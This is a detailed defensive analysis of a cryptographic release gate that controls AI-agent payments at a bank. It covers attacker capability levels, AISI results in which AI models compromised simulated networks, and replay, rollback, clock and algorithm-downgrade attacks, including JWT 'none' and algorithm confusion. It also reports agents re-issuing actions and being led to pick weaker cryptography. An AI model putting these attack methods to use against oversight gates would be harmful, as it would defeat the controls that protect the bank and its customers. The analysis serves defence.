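> Even if an attacker up to OC3, including any one employee, controls the compute plane, every payment the gate releases still has its own authorization from the issuer. This relies on the bank's rules, which require three people to use the root key and prevent any employee from changing the issuer or a gate alone.

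The corresponding claim at OC5 would be:

> If an OC5 operation controls the compute plane but has not reached the authority plane, its operators or its suppliers, every payment the gate releases still has its own authorization from the issuer.

The OC5 claim may well be true, but it applies only to an operation of a thousand specialists that keeps to one route. A reader who sees "withstands OC5" without that condition will think the claim covers every route. Stating two levels would be more accurate. For example, the bank could say that it assumes it will lose the compute plane to an OC5 operation and that it has built the authority plane to withstand OC3. The gate as a whole then withstands OC3, because a stronger attacker can attack the authority plane.

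Campbell's example is nearer the lower end. The attacker in his federal-agency scenario is "state-aligned" but has no team of exploit developers, and the $30,000 budget alone would put the operation between OC2 and OC3. Campbell says the operation doesn't need the sophistication of a state. On this reading, he is defending against an attacker with a small budget and very good software. That is sensible, since most banks will face many more such attackers than OC5 operations. But he also aligns the design with the US National Security Agency's cryptographic requirements for national security systems, whose owners do face OC5 operations, and approved algorithms don't protect those owners from a bribed administrator.

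### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

The security firm AISLE has disputed that a new model created a new class of threat. By Campbell's account, AISLE recovered twelve prominent vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed, using a comparable scaffold and a model with only 3.6 billion active parameters, far smaller than leading models. AISLE concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". If AISLE is right, naming a threat level after one company's model wrongly attributes the danger to the model rather than the system, and assessments that rely on the label exaggerate what the model added.

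Campbell accepts AISLE's result but rejects the conclusion drawn from it. He replies that his definition already covers a whole system, because capability is only one of its five indicators. The result shows that people outside any vetted group can get the capability, a possibility his access indicator already covers. He also uses the result to argue for release gates. If dangerous capability is widely available, restricting access to the best models won't work for long, and operators need defences that don't depend on who has which model.

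The argument for gates is sound, but the finding is a bigger problem for Campbell's capability indicator than he admits. The indicator compares a system's test scores with those of the previous generation of leading models. If a small, cheap model in a good scaffold can do the same damage, an operator who tests models without their scaffolds will place a dangerous system outside the class. The indicator works only if the tests cover the model and the scaffold together. AISLE's evidence is also limited. Recovering a known vulnerability is easier than finding an unknown one, especially if the tester can direct the model to the right piece of code, and neither is the same as getting through a whole network.

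Later evidence supports each side on different targets. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks and to cheap open models or illegally resold access. None of the exploited weaknesses was new. This is close to AISLE's view that a good scaffold and an ordinary model are enough. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) likewise argues that the unit of risk is increasingly the model with its tools, scaffold and autonomy, although the company is a defence contractor with an interest in demand for cyber work.

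The model makes a large difference against harder targets. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, compared two OpenAI models released in 2026. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did not identify, including flaws in widely deployed software. The bank has reason to worry about attackers with cheap models as well as those with leading ones. A cheap model in a good scaffold will find the old upload page that the bank forgot to put behind a gate, and a leading model may find a new flaw in the issuer's operating system.

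### From April to December 2026

The Mythos-class label is based on tests of Claude Mythos Preview that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in April 2026. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had succeeded at that level before April 2025. AISI also ran it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated company had no active defenders, and Campbell notes that the result shows capability against weakly defended systems rather than hardened ones.

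AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models were already ahead of that trend. At that rate, if the bank reviews its threat model once a year, attackers' software would be able to handle tasks almost six times as long by the next review. The estimate is based on few long tasks, so the exact factor is uncertain.

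On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder test. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. AISI planted no route for the attacker to find. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes separate domains for office work, administration and research, a dedicated workstation for privileged administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on the machines. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login for its domains. It had to obtain the research domain administrator's password hash, which would give it control of that domain's Windows systems.

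GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its finished runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

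| AISI test | Model | Complete attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Weak, with no active defenders |
| The Last Ones, later version | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | Weak, with no active defenders |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | Hardened, with automated protection but no incident response |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Hardened, with automated protection but no incident response |

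Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended bank. No person or AI was watching for intruders, the network was small, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. Zorz also reports that a mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network without first breaking into one. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help.

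Even with these limits, the result weakens the assumption, reasonable in April, that AI attackers threaten badly run networks but cannot reach a carefully built authority plane. The root key in its HSM may still be safe. The issuer is more exposed, because Campbell allows its key to be kept in a hardened software vault instead of an HSM. If the issuer runs in a Windows domain, an attacker who becomes that domain's administrator may be able to make the issuer sign anything without seeing the key. The bank would then lose its money even though all three of Campbell's exclusions still held.

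AI's low cost also makes attackers harder to place on RAND's scale. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which is within the time and budget of an OC1 amateur. RAND defines its levels by what an operation is comparable to, so someone with such a model might belong well above OC1 for digital attacks. The same person still couldn't bribe an HSM custodian or swap a device in transit. Because AI raises only some of an attacker's abilities, a single level no longer describes the whole attacker well.

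Few attackers can use GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards today, but that protection is temporary. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an open-weight model, which anyone can download and strip of its safeguards, performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges. Neither completed the hardest range. Kimi's weights became public in November, about five months after the Anthropic model. In July, AISI estimated this gap at four to seven months, longer than the roughly three months in Campbell's scenario. If the gap holds, attackers could have an open equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra between spring and summer 2027, about when Campbell set his imagined attack.

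Campbell foresaw part of this problem and defined capability relative to the previous generation, so that nobody has to rewrite the threshold after each new record. But because the threshold moves, Claude Mythos Preview no longer outperforms the generation before the current one. It stays in the class only because it completed a long simulated attack, which meets the alternative condition. That condition sets a minimum but no upper limit, so the claim "withstands a Mythos-class attacker" covers GPT-6.2 Astra and everything after it, although the evidence Campbell cites stops in April.

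The bank can avoid this by writing down what an attacker can do instead of naming a class of attacker. For example, it could assume that an attacker can gain administrator rights in any Windows domain that the compute plane can reach, and then keep the issuer and the gates out of all such domains. It should date the assumption and say which new test result would make it reconsider. The NCSC's response to Zero Energy, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), gives a reason not to wait for the annual review. It warns that the pace of progress changes every organisation's risk calculation.

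### An attacker defined by powers instead of skill

RAND and Campbell both estimate what an attacker is likely to manage. Cryptographers have an older method, in which they list an attacker's powers and assume the attacker uses them perfectly. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983), by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, describes an attacker who controls the whole network. In the usual modern version, this attacker can read, block, alter and invent messages, and can also take part as an ordinary user. The only limit is that the attacker can't sign or decrypt anything without the right key.

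Campbell's design fits this model well. Requests and records travel between the issuer and the gate through the compute plane, so the compute plane acts as the hostile network. The agent's software is a legitimate user that the attacker has taken over. Campbell's exclusions of the root key and broken signatures correspond to the cryptographic limit.

A Dolev-Yao attacker has no skill level, so a proof against it covers every possible sequence of messages, including any that a future AI could find. If someone proved the gate's guarantee in a tool such as Tamarin, the proof would not go out of date when a stronger AI appeared. But it would cover only the protocol, not break-ins at the issuer or bugs in the gate's code, such as two parsers that read the same payment differently. A more capable AI helps the attacker with these break-ins and bugs, so RAND's levels and AISI's tests are relevant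 to them.

In the basic Dolev-Yao model, honest parties keep all their secrets, so the model captures little about partial failure. *Know Your Enemy* (David Basin and Cas Cremers, 2014) fills this gap with separate rules that let the attacker learn particular secrets, such as long-term keys, the keys for one session, random numbers, or the contents of a program's memory. The rules also specify whose secrets the attacker learns and when. Combining the rules in different ways produces a family of attackers, from weak to strong. A protocol ranks at least as high as another if it keeps its guarantee against every attacker in the family that the other withstands. Basin and Cremers built the rules into Scyther, an automated analysis tool, and used it to rank key-agreement protocols.

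The same method can compare designs for a release gate. Suppose the bank considers a stricter gate that requires matching records from two independent issuers, which Campbell's specification doesn't provide for. A rough ranking, by argument and not by formal proof, looks like this:

| What the attacker learns | Gate with one issuer | Gate with two issuers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the authority plane | Guarantee holds | Guarantee holds |
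| The contents of a gate's memory | Guarantee holds | Guarantee holds |
| One issuer's key, after its certificate has expired | Guarantee holds | Guarantee holds |
| One issuer's key, while its certificate is valid | Guarantee fails | Guarantee holds |
| The root key | Guarantee fails | Guarantee fails |

The gate with two issuers ranks higher because it withstands every attacker the other gate does, plus one more. Neither gate withstands an attacker who has the root key, since that attacker can certify as many false issuers as they need. An attacker gains nothing by reading a gate's memory, because a gate checks signatures with public keys and holds no signing key.

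Basin and Cremers's rules cover what an attacker learns, and for a gate the bank has to add rules about what an attacker can change. An attacker who can write to the gate's memory could replace the root's public key with their own, or delete the list of transaction numbers the gate has already accepted. An attacker who can set the gate's clock back could make an expired certificate valid again, so even the third row of the table depends on the clock.

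RAND's levels can then help the bank decide which rows it has to plan for. At OC3 it should plan for the theft of an issuer's key while the certificate is valid, because one administrator of the key vault may be able to take it. This is a reason to have the second issuer, provided that different people run it. At OC5 the bank should also plan for the loss of the root key, which a second issuer under the same root would not protect against.

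## Replay, stale approvals and rollback

An attacker who copies the authorization record for the $8,400 payment can present it again, and the signatures will verify every time until the record expires. The gate's guarantee allows each authorization only one release, which a successful replay would violate. Replay is harder to stop than forgery because the gate needs only a public key to verify a signature, but it needs an accurate list of past releases to recognise a second use.

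Replay can happen without an attacker, because agents retry requests that time out and debugging tools sometimes resend recorded traffic. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) examines the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which an agent carries a signed mandate to a merchant. AP2 specifies signatures and expiry times but doesn't require the verifier to refuse a mandate it has already accepted.

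### Five defences and what they leave

Campbell gives each record five defences against reuse.

| Defence | Reuse it stops | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the output | Attaching the record to another output | The record for $8,400 arrives with an instruction for $9,400 |
| Target and gate identifiers | Taking the record to another system or gate | A record for the payment system arrives at the customer database |
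| Single-use transaction number | Presenting the record again after a release | An attacker resubmits yesterday's payment |
| Random number | The same, even if an attacker can predict transaction numbers | An attacker resubmits yesterday's payment |
| Hashes of the runtime configuration | Using the record after the model or its software has changed | A record from before a model update arrives after it |

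Only the transaction number and the random number require the gate to store anything about past payments. The random number adds little, because a replayed record repeats both values and the gate would detect the replay from either one. The configuration hashes also mean that every queued payment needs a new record when the bank updates its model.

One case remains open. As Campbell acknowledges, an attacker who captures a record before the gate has processed it can deliver the original output, though no other. From the compute plane, the attacker can hold the payment back and submit it at any time in the 48 hours. Suppose the bank finds out on Tuesday that Monday's invoice was fake and deletes the payment from the agent's queue. The attacker can submit a saved copy that evening, and the gate will release it.

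None of the twelve steps checks for cancelled records. The bank can easily add this check by putting a cancelled payment's transaction number on the gate's list of used numbers, so that step 9 rejects the payment. A cancellation and a release may arrive together, so both must go through the same list, and whichever reaches it first takes effect. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in CapLease, a system that limits how many times an agent can use one approval.

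### How much the gate has to store

The transaction number and the random number are 16 bytes each, so the gate stores 32 bytes per payment. At 5,000 payments an hour and 48 hours of validity, it has to keep 240,000 entries, or about 7.7 MB, which any server can hold in memory.

Campbell asks for a "bounded" set of transaction numbers but doesn't give the bound. For the random numbers, he ties the bound to the longest validity period, since older records fail the expiry check anyway. An engineer could still read "bounded" as a fixed size. If the gate keeps only the latest 100,000 entries, it drops each payment's transaction number after 20 hours, and an attacker can replay the record for the remaining 28 hours before it expires.

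An attacker might also shorten those 20 hours. If the issuer will sign 20,000 records an hour, the attacker can request and submit that many, and the gate will drop each entry after five hours. The gate should therefore delete entries by age and never by count. If the list fills up, the gate has to reject new payments.

The verifier that Lan and colleagues built keeps each number for a full validity period from the moment of use. A mandate's validity starts earlier, when it is issued, so the stored number always outlasts the mandate.

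### Turning back the clock

The expiry check, which makes it safe for the gate to delete old numbers, depends on the clock. Campbell's pseudocode compares each record with the current time but doesn't specify the source of that time. If the gate gets the time from an unauthenticated network service, an attacker may be able to change it without breaking into the gate.

Suppose the issuer signs a record at 9:00 on Monday. The gate releases the payment an hour later and deletes the record's numbers from its list when the record expires at 9:00 on Wednesday. On Friday an attacker sets the clock back to Tuesday. The record is within its validity period again, and its numbers are no longer on the list. The issuer's certificate is still valid, and the hash, target and gate all match because this is the same payment. Unless the bank has changed its model or agent software since Monday, the gate pays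 the supplier a second time. An attacker with copies of all the old records could replay up to 240,000 payments for each setting of the clock.

A clock that jumps forward is also dangerous, because the gate deletes numbers from its list too early. Once someone corrects the clock, the records with those numbers are valid again and can be replayed.

Storing one more value solves both problems. The gate keeps the latest expiry time among all the entries it has deleted, and rejects any record that expires at or before that time. No deleted entry can then lead to a second payment, whatever the clock shows. In normal operation, this rule rejects no records that the expiry check would accept. After the clock jumps forward, it also rejects records for some payments that have not yet gone out, and the bank has to request new ones.

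### Several copies of one gate

A bank would probably run several copies of its gate so that one failure doesn't stop all payments. If two copies use the same identifier but keep separate lists, an attacker can send one record to both, and each copy will release the payment. A single gate that handles requests in parallel can also release a payment twice. Step 9 looks up a number and adds it to the list in two separate instructions, so two requests can both look up the number before either adds it.

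The lookup and the addition must be a single operation that no other request can interrupt, on one list that all the copies share. Lan and colleagues built their verifier this way and tested it in simulations with many simultaneous requests. It stopped all the replayed or redirected mandates, while a baseline that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none. The verifier took about 3.8 milliseconds per check at 10,000 transactions a second, 7,200 times the bank's rate. Because it was designed to catch the simulated attacks, the test is better evidence about speed than about security.

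A backup list that lags behind the main one makes replay possible again. If the backup is five seconds behind when it takes over, an attacker can replay about seven recent payments.

Alternatively, the bank can give each copy of the gate its own identifier. Each record then works at only one copy, so the lists don't have to agree. Das similarly allows a limit shared by many machines to be divided into separate allowances, so that no two machines can use the same unit. But if a copy fails, its unused records won't work anywhere else, and the bank has to find out which payments went through before it requests new ones.

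### When a release stops halfway

Campbell puts the list check after the hash check, which prevents an easy form of sabotage. If an attacker attaches the wrong instruction to a genuine record, the submission fails at step 8, before the gate stores the record's numbers, so the real payment can still go through. If the steps were reversed, anyone with a copy of the record could submit it with a junk file and make it unusable for the real payment.

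The gate stores the numbers before it writes to the audit log in step 11. If the log's disk is full, the gate blocks the payment, and a second attempt fails at step 9 because the numbers are already on the list. The formal guarantee still holds, but the supplier has to wait until the issuer signs a new record. An attacker who can disable the log can delay every payment the agent submits in the same way.

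Storing the numbers after the release would be worse, since a crash between the two could lead to a second payment. The bank could instead write the list entry and the log entry in one database transaction, so that either both are saved or neither is. A crash just before the payment engine receives the instruction would still leave a log entry for a release that never happened.

Das's reference code has the same limitation. It marks an authority as used before it returns the result, so a crash can leave the authority used up with no result delivered. Das describes this as an "at-most-once" property and prefers it to silently restoring an authority that may already have taken effect.

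Safe retries depend on the receiving system. Xu and colleagues attach a fixed key to each approved action and send the same key with every retry. If the receiving system has already acted on that key, it returns the earlier result instead of acting again. The bank could use its transaction number as the key, but step 12 passes only the output to the payment engine, so the bank would also have to send the number. Some actions are safe to repeat without a key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends commands such as "set position to X" over "increase by X". Each repeat of a payment increases the payee's balance again, so payments need the key.

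The order of steps also affects what investigators can see later. A replay fails at step 9, before the logging step, although Campbell says elsewhere that the log records every release decision. The bank should log rejections too, because a burst of duplicates may be the first sign of an attack or a faulty retry loop.

### A hardware gate with one counter

In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate that also marks an approval as used before acting on it. The gate is part of a reprogrammable chip and controls an accelerator, a circuit that does a language model's matrix multiplications. Normally, software starts a job by writing a series of values, such as memory addresses and matrix sizes, into the accelerator's registers, and the accelerator runs with whatever values are there. With WADJET, a separate board approves the whole job, encrypts it and gives it a sequence number.

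The gate verifies the whole job before releasing any of it. It then checks that the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted before, stores the new number, and only then writes the first value to the accelerator. If the job fails partway through, nobody can run it again under the same approval.

El-Hadedy ran a small language model 100 times, and the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. It released none of 12,600 jobs altered in one place and none of 2,100 exact repeats. The repeats were still correctly authenticated, so only the sequence check stopped them. The tests submitted jobs one at a time and in order, but a formal proof of the gate's release logic covers every possible sequence of inputs. To test the proof, El-Hadedy planted 12 faults in the design, including one that stored the sequence number after the release, and the proof failed for each.

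The counter takes eight bytes, compared with the bank's 7.7 MB, and needs no clock, but jobs must arrive in order. If job 12 arrives before job 11, job 11 can never run. Payments wait in queues for different lengths of time, so this rule would block many legitimate ones. An attacker could also cancel all the older payments by submitting the newest first.

For systems that must accept jobs out of order, El-Hadedy points to a window of recent sequence numbers, the kind network protocols use. If the bank's issuer numbered its records consecutively for each gate, the gate could store one bit for each of the latest 240,000 numbers and reject anything older. That would take only 30 kilobytes.

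A reset clears WADJET's counter, so trusted software loads a new key at every restart, and all older jobs fail authentication. In a test, the gate rejected a job captured before a restart. This protection works only if an attacker can't reset the chip and load the old key again.

### Restarts and restored backups

If the bank's gate keeps its list of used records only in memory, a restart erases it, and an attacker can replay any payment whose record hasn't expired. Saving the list to disk solves this for an ordinary restart but not for a rollback, in which someone restores the gate to an earlier state. If an administrator restores the midnight backup at noon, the gate loses 12 hours of entries, and 60,000 used records look unused.

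Das requires protection against this. In Das's example, a customer is allowed 100 detailed outputs from a model. After the hundredth, an attacker restores an old snapshot of the software, in which the count is 20. A protected copy of the count is still 100, so the customer gets no more outputs. Das leaves the mechanism open, and a system doesn't have to write to protected storage for every release, as long as no crash or restoration can make used authority valid again. The bank could, for example, save the list together with the value of a hardware counter that can only go up. On starting, the gate would compare the saved value with the counter and refuse to run if the list was outdated.

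Das's reference code doesn't meet this requirement, as the draft states. The code keeps its count in an ordinary SQLite database. The count survives a normal restart, but an attacker can roll it back by restoring a virtual machine snapshot or an earlier disk image. The software therefore reports its rollback protection as "false". It also runs on a single local database and can't coordinate several sites. Das reports that all 14 tests passed, but none of them used protected hardware.

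Campbell doesn't specify what happens to the list when the gate restarts, but the gate could rebuild it from the audit log, because the log is append-only and the gate writes to it before every release. The bank would have to keep the log out of the gate's own backups and make sure that it includes transaction numbers, which appear in Campbell's description of the log but not in step 11.

The authority plane can also give the gate a new identifier whenever someone restarts or restores it. Every older record contains the old identifier, so it fails at step 6, much as old jobs fail under WADJET's new key. The bank then has to work out which payments had not gone out and request new records for them.

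### A second record for the same payment

All these measures stop a record from being used twice, but a duplicate payment can also arrive with a new record. Xu and colleagues call this "semantic replay". In their example, a user approves one transfer of $500 and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent asks again, the issuer creates a new single-use token, and the money goes out twice.

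The same could happen with the bank's $8,400 payment. The issuer would give the second request a new transaction number, and the gate would release both payments. The formal guarantee would hold, since there would be two authorizations and two releases.

Xu and colleagues tested how agents behave when they can't tell whether an action has succeeded. They ran three families of models on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, for a total of 10,152 runs, and found that agents frequently repeated the call. CapLease prevents duplicates by keeping a permanent entry for each combination of action and user confirmation. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing entry instead of a new allowance. A plain server database with the same entries worked equally well, so the protection comes from the stored entries, not the token's design. Adding fields to the bank's authorization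 record wouldn't prevent duplicates if the issuer kept no list of the payments it had already approved.

When an agent works unattended, the bank has no user confirmation to count. It could instead allow one record per invoice, using the invoice's number in its accounts system. The agent's software must not be able to create these numbers, or an attacker could enter one invoice twice. This is a rule for the issuer, so the threat model should list duplicate requests separately from the replays that the gate stops.

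### Approvals that outlive their reasons

A record can be unused and unexpired but no longer justified. Suppose the issuer signs a payment to a supplier, and an hour later the bank removes that supplier from its register because of a fraud warning. The record contains hashes of the model and its software but nothing about the register, so the gate could still release the payment.

In *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested this problem in Lightcap, a system that checks AI-written answers before publishing them. When the checker approves an answer, Lightcap issues a receipt tied to the exact text, the user's request and a "contract" that sets out what the answer must do. A small model answered 100 questions about supplied passages, and a larger model acting as the checker approved 65 answers. The researchers then changed one thing at a time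 and tested whether the old receipt still worked, both at publication and in a recovery routine that restores an earlier approved answer.

| Changed after approval | Trials | Accepted at publication | Accepted in recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| The answer | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| The request | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| The contract | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| The evidence | 65 | 65 | 0 |

The recovery routine compares a fingerprint of the evidence, but the publication check ignores the evidence, so the check was certain to accept all 65 cases. The result therefore demonstrates a design flaw and doesn't estimate how often stale answers get through in practice. Alpay and Alpay made the changes themselves and don't report a real attack. They also prove that no rule based only on the answer, the request and the contract can distinguish current evidence from outdated evidence.

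To fix this, they put a version number for the evidence in the receipt. When they added the evidence fingerprint to the publication check, the check rejected all 65 stale approvals. The bank could similarly put the version number of the supplier's register entry in each record and have the gate compare it with the current one. A single version number for the whole register would be simpler, but then a change to any supplier's entry would invalidate every unused record.

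Das uses a broad version number of this kind, called a security epoch. When the epoch advances from 7 to 8, the gate rejects every authority from epoch 7. This suits an emergency in which the bank wants to stop everything at once. The check is easy to overlook. A review of Das's code found that an authority could remain usable after the epoch changed, so Das added an epoch comparison at the moment of release.

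Once a gate rejects a stale approval, someone or something has to assess the output again, and may get it wrong. Alpay and Alpay tested Lightcap's checker on a separate set of answers that people had already labelled. Even with the largest of three models, it approved 291 of the 302 answers that contained unsupported claims. A simpler prompt, which asked only whether the evidence supported every claim, let through 41 of the 302 but also rejected about a third of the good answers.

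A short gap also remains between the gate's last check and the payment. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied a similar gap in AI agents, where a file or web response changes after the agent checks it but before the agent acts. Three defences together reduced the share of runs with this flaw only from 12% to 8%. There is little research on the problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists just one other paper, which found the flaw in ten open-source browser agents.

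The bank can reduce most of these risks by shortening the validity period. Payments don't need a signed record while they wait in a queue. If the issuer signs each record only when the payment is due, one hour of validity may be enough. At most 5,000 records would then be valid at any moment instead of 240,000, and an attacker who held back a payment would have an hour to use it instead of two days.

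## Downgrade and the cryptographic assumptions

A replay needs a genuine signature from the issuer. An attacker who could get a false signature past the gate could write a new record for any payment instead of replaying an old one. One way to get a false signature accepted is a downgrade, in which the attacker tricks the gate into checking the record with a weak algorithm. The other is to break the algorithm the gate should use. Campbell claims that the design stops downgrades but assumes that nobody can break the approved algorithms. The bank can test its own gate for downgrades, but it has to rely on cryptographers to assess the algorithms' strength and should revisit the assumption when they publish new results.

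### A fixed list of algorithms

Web tokens show what can go wrong when a message names its own algorithm. A web token is a signed statement, such as "this user is an administrator", with a header that names the algorithm for checking it. One permitted name is "none", for tokens without a signature. An attacker can write a false token, put "none" in the header and leave out the signature. A receiver that follows the header will accept it.

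A related attack, algorithm confusion, works even on receivers that require a signature. If the receiver normally checks tokens with a public key, the attacker changes the algorithm named in the token's header to HS256, in which both sides use the same secret key. A flawed library then uses the public key as that secret. Anyone can look up the public key, so the attacker can compute a value that passes the check without breaking either algorithm.

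*A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (2026) describes a test of both attacks on a verifier that accepts only one algorithm and first checks that the header names it. The verifier rejected both tokens without running a signature check. The paper attributes this result to the fixed list of accepted algorithms, not to the software library. Some released libraries have accepted "none", and in others the programmer usually has to supply the list and may forget.

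Campbell's gate also has a fixed list of signature schemes, which the operator installs and nothing in a record can change. The list contains ML-DSA-65 and SLH-DSA-SHA2-192s, and the gate accepts only SLH-DSA-SHA2-192s on the certificate that the root signs. The record's signature also covers the field that names the algorithm, but the gate still needs the list because it has to pick a verifier before it can check the signature.

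### The mismatch in step 4

Step 4 checks every signature below the root's. For each record, Campbell's pseudocode runs the ML-DSA verifier and then checks that the record names one of the two schemes on the list. The list includes SLH-DSA for longer chains, in which the root might certify a regional office for several years and the office then certifies its own issuers. But an SLH-DSA signature can't pass an ML-DSA verifier, so a gate built exactly from the pseudocode would reject everything the regional office signed with SLH-DSA. The bank's own chain still works because step 4 checks only its payment record, which the issuer signs with ML-DSA-65.

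As written, the mistake blocks genuine payments but doesn't release false ones. An engineer who sees the regional office's records fail might add a line that reads the algorithm's name from the record and calls the matching verifier. This obvious fix is more dangerous than the mistake because it lets an attacker choose the algorithm, which is how some JSON Web Token libraries came to accept forged tokens.

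An attacker would gain little at first with these two schemes. An ML-DSA-65 public key is 1,952 bytes and an SLH-DSA-SHA2-192s public key is 48 bytes, so a verifier that checks the length rejects a key from the other scheme. But the gate would now depend on that check. If the engineer also kept Campbell's order, the gate would run the verifier before checking the list, and an attacker could choose which of the library's old and little-tested verifiers to send a malicious file to.

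A safer repair ties the algorithm to the key. Campbell's records use COSE, an IETF format for signed data. Prorock and Steele (2026), in *ML-DSA for JOSE and COSE*, require every key of the type they define to include the name of its algorithm. Each certificate in the chain contains the next signer's key, so the gate can start at the root and work down:

1. Take the public key and its algorithm from a certificate that has already passed.
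2. Reject the algorithm if it isn't on the list for this kind of record.
3. Reject the next record if it names a different algorithm.
4. Run the verifier for that algorithm.

Campbell's loop works up from the payment record instead, so in a longer chain it uses keys from certificates it has not yet verified. The result is the same if every check passes, but working from the top down avoids running a verifier on a key the attacker supplied. The bank has no regional offices and can also remove SLH-DSA from step 4.

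The abstract of Campbell's journal version names the federal standards behind the design but not the gate's steps, so it doesn't show whether he corrected this step.

### Old formats, old software and old models

An attacker can also try to downgrade the record format instead of the algorithm. Every record has a format version, but none of the twelve steps checks it. Campbell has defined only version 1, so no older version exists yet. Suppose the bank creates a version 2 that adds the version number of the supplier's register entry, so that the gate can stop payments to removed suppliers. If the issuer still signs version 1 on request, the attacker's software can request version 1 and get a record without the new field.

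*VectorSmuggle* (2026) proposes signed records for entries in AI search databases. Its first verification rule is to reject any format version the verifier doesn't support. The bank needs this check and a date after which the gate refuses a version it can still read. The changeover can be quick because records are valid for only 48 hours. If the issuer stops signing version 1 at 9:00 on Monday, the last such record expires at 9:00 on Wednesday, and the gate can drop the format then.

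Old gate software is a bigger risk, because it may contain a flaw that the bank has since fixed. The developer's signature on the old version is still genuine, so an installer that checks only the signature will put the flaw back. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, found the same limit in a tool that checks a saved machine-learning model before a program loads it. The tool's hashes and shared key could detect altered files but could not show that a file was current, so an old model with its own genuine records passed. The gate's installer therefore needs a minimum version number that can only increase, kept in protected storage. Otherwise, restoring an old backup could bring back both the flaw and an old list of algorithms.

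Step 7 compares the model hash in the record with the current model's hash, so a record for an old model fails as long as the gate's own value is up to date. The rule for the agent software is looser, because its version only has to be "attested", meaning that someone has signed a statement vouching for it. If the bank never withdraws the statement for last year's version, a record for that version still passes. The bank should set the gate to accept only the versions now in use, although an attacker on the compute plane could still misreport which version is running.

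The gate's list of algorithms is a setting that someone has to maintain. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) found that AI agents managing server settings can be led to choose older, weaker cryptography, so the bank should not let an agent edit the list.

### Why the root and the issuer use different schemes

SLH-DSA builds a signature from a large tree of hashes. To forge one, an attacker would have to find inputs that produce particular hash values, a problem cryptographers have studied for decades. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes signing fast and keys small, but attackers might be able to exploit that structure.

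The root signs one certificate every 90 days, so it can use a slow scheme with large signatures and conservative assumptions. The issuer signs 5,000 records an hour and needs a fast one. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) makes a similar division, recommending ML-DSA for certificate systems and internet applications and hash-based signatures for uses such as firmware. The federal standards FIPS 204 and FIPS 205 set the sizes:

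| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Role at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | Issuer |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Stronger alternative for the issuer |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | Smaller alternative for the root |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-192s | 48 bytes | 16,224 bytes | Root |

The issuer's signatures add up to about 16.5 MB an hour. The root's signature is on the certificate, and sending that signature with every payment adds another 81 MB an hour. A bank's network could easily carry either amount.

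Most of Campbell's estimated one to two milliseconds per release is spent verifying the root's SLH-DSA signature, since an ML-DSA-65 check takes less than a millisecond. The gate can save that time by caching the result of the certificate's verification, though it must still check the certificate's expiry for every payment. The "s" in the scheme's name stands for "small". According to an IETF specification for SLH-DSA certificates, the alternative "fast" versions sign faster but verify more slowly. The small version is the right choice here because the root rarely signs and the gates verify often.

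The conservative root does not protect the payments if someone breaks ML-DSA. The issuer's certificate passes through the compute plane, so an attacker could take the public key from it and forge payment records without attacking the root. The root does provide a way to recover. It could certify a new issuer key under another scheme without the bank having to install a new root key in every gate. The obvious replacement is SLH-DSA, which the gates already need to verify the root's signature. But because of the mismatch in step 4, a gate built from the pseudocode would reject every payment record signed with SLH-DSA.

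### The assumptions in December 2026

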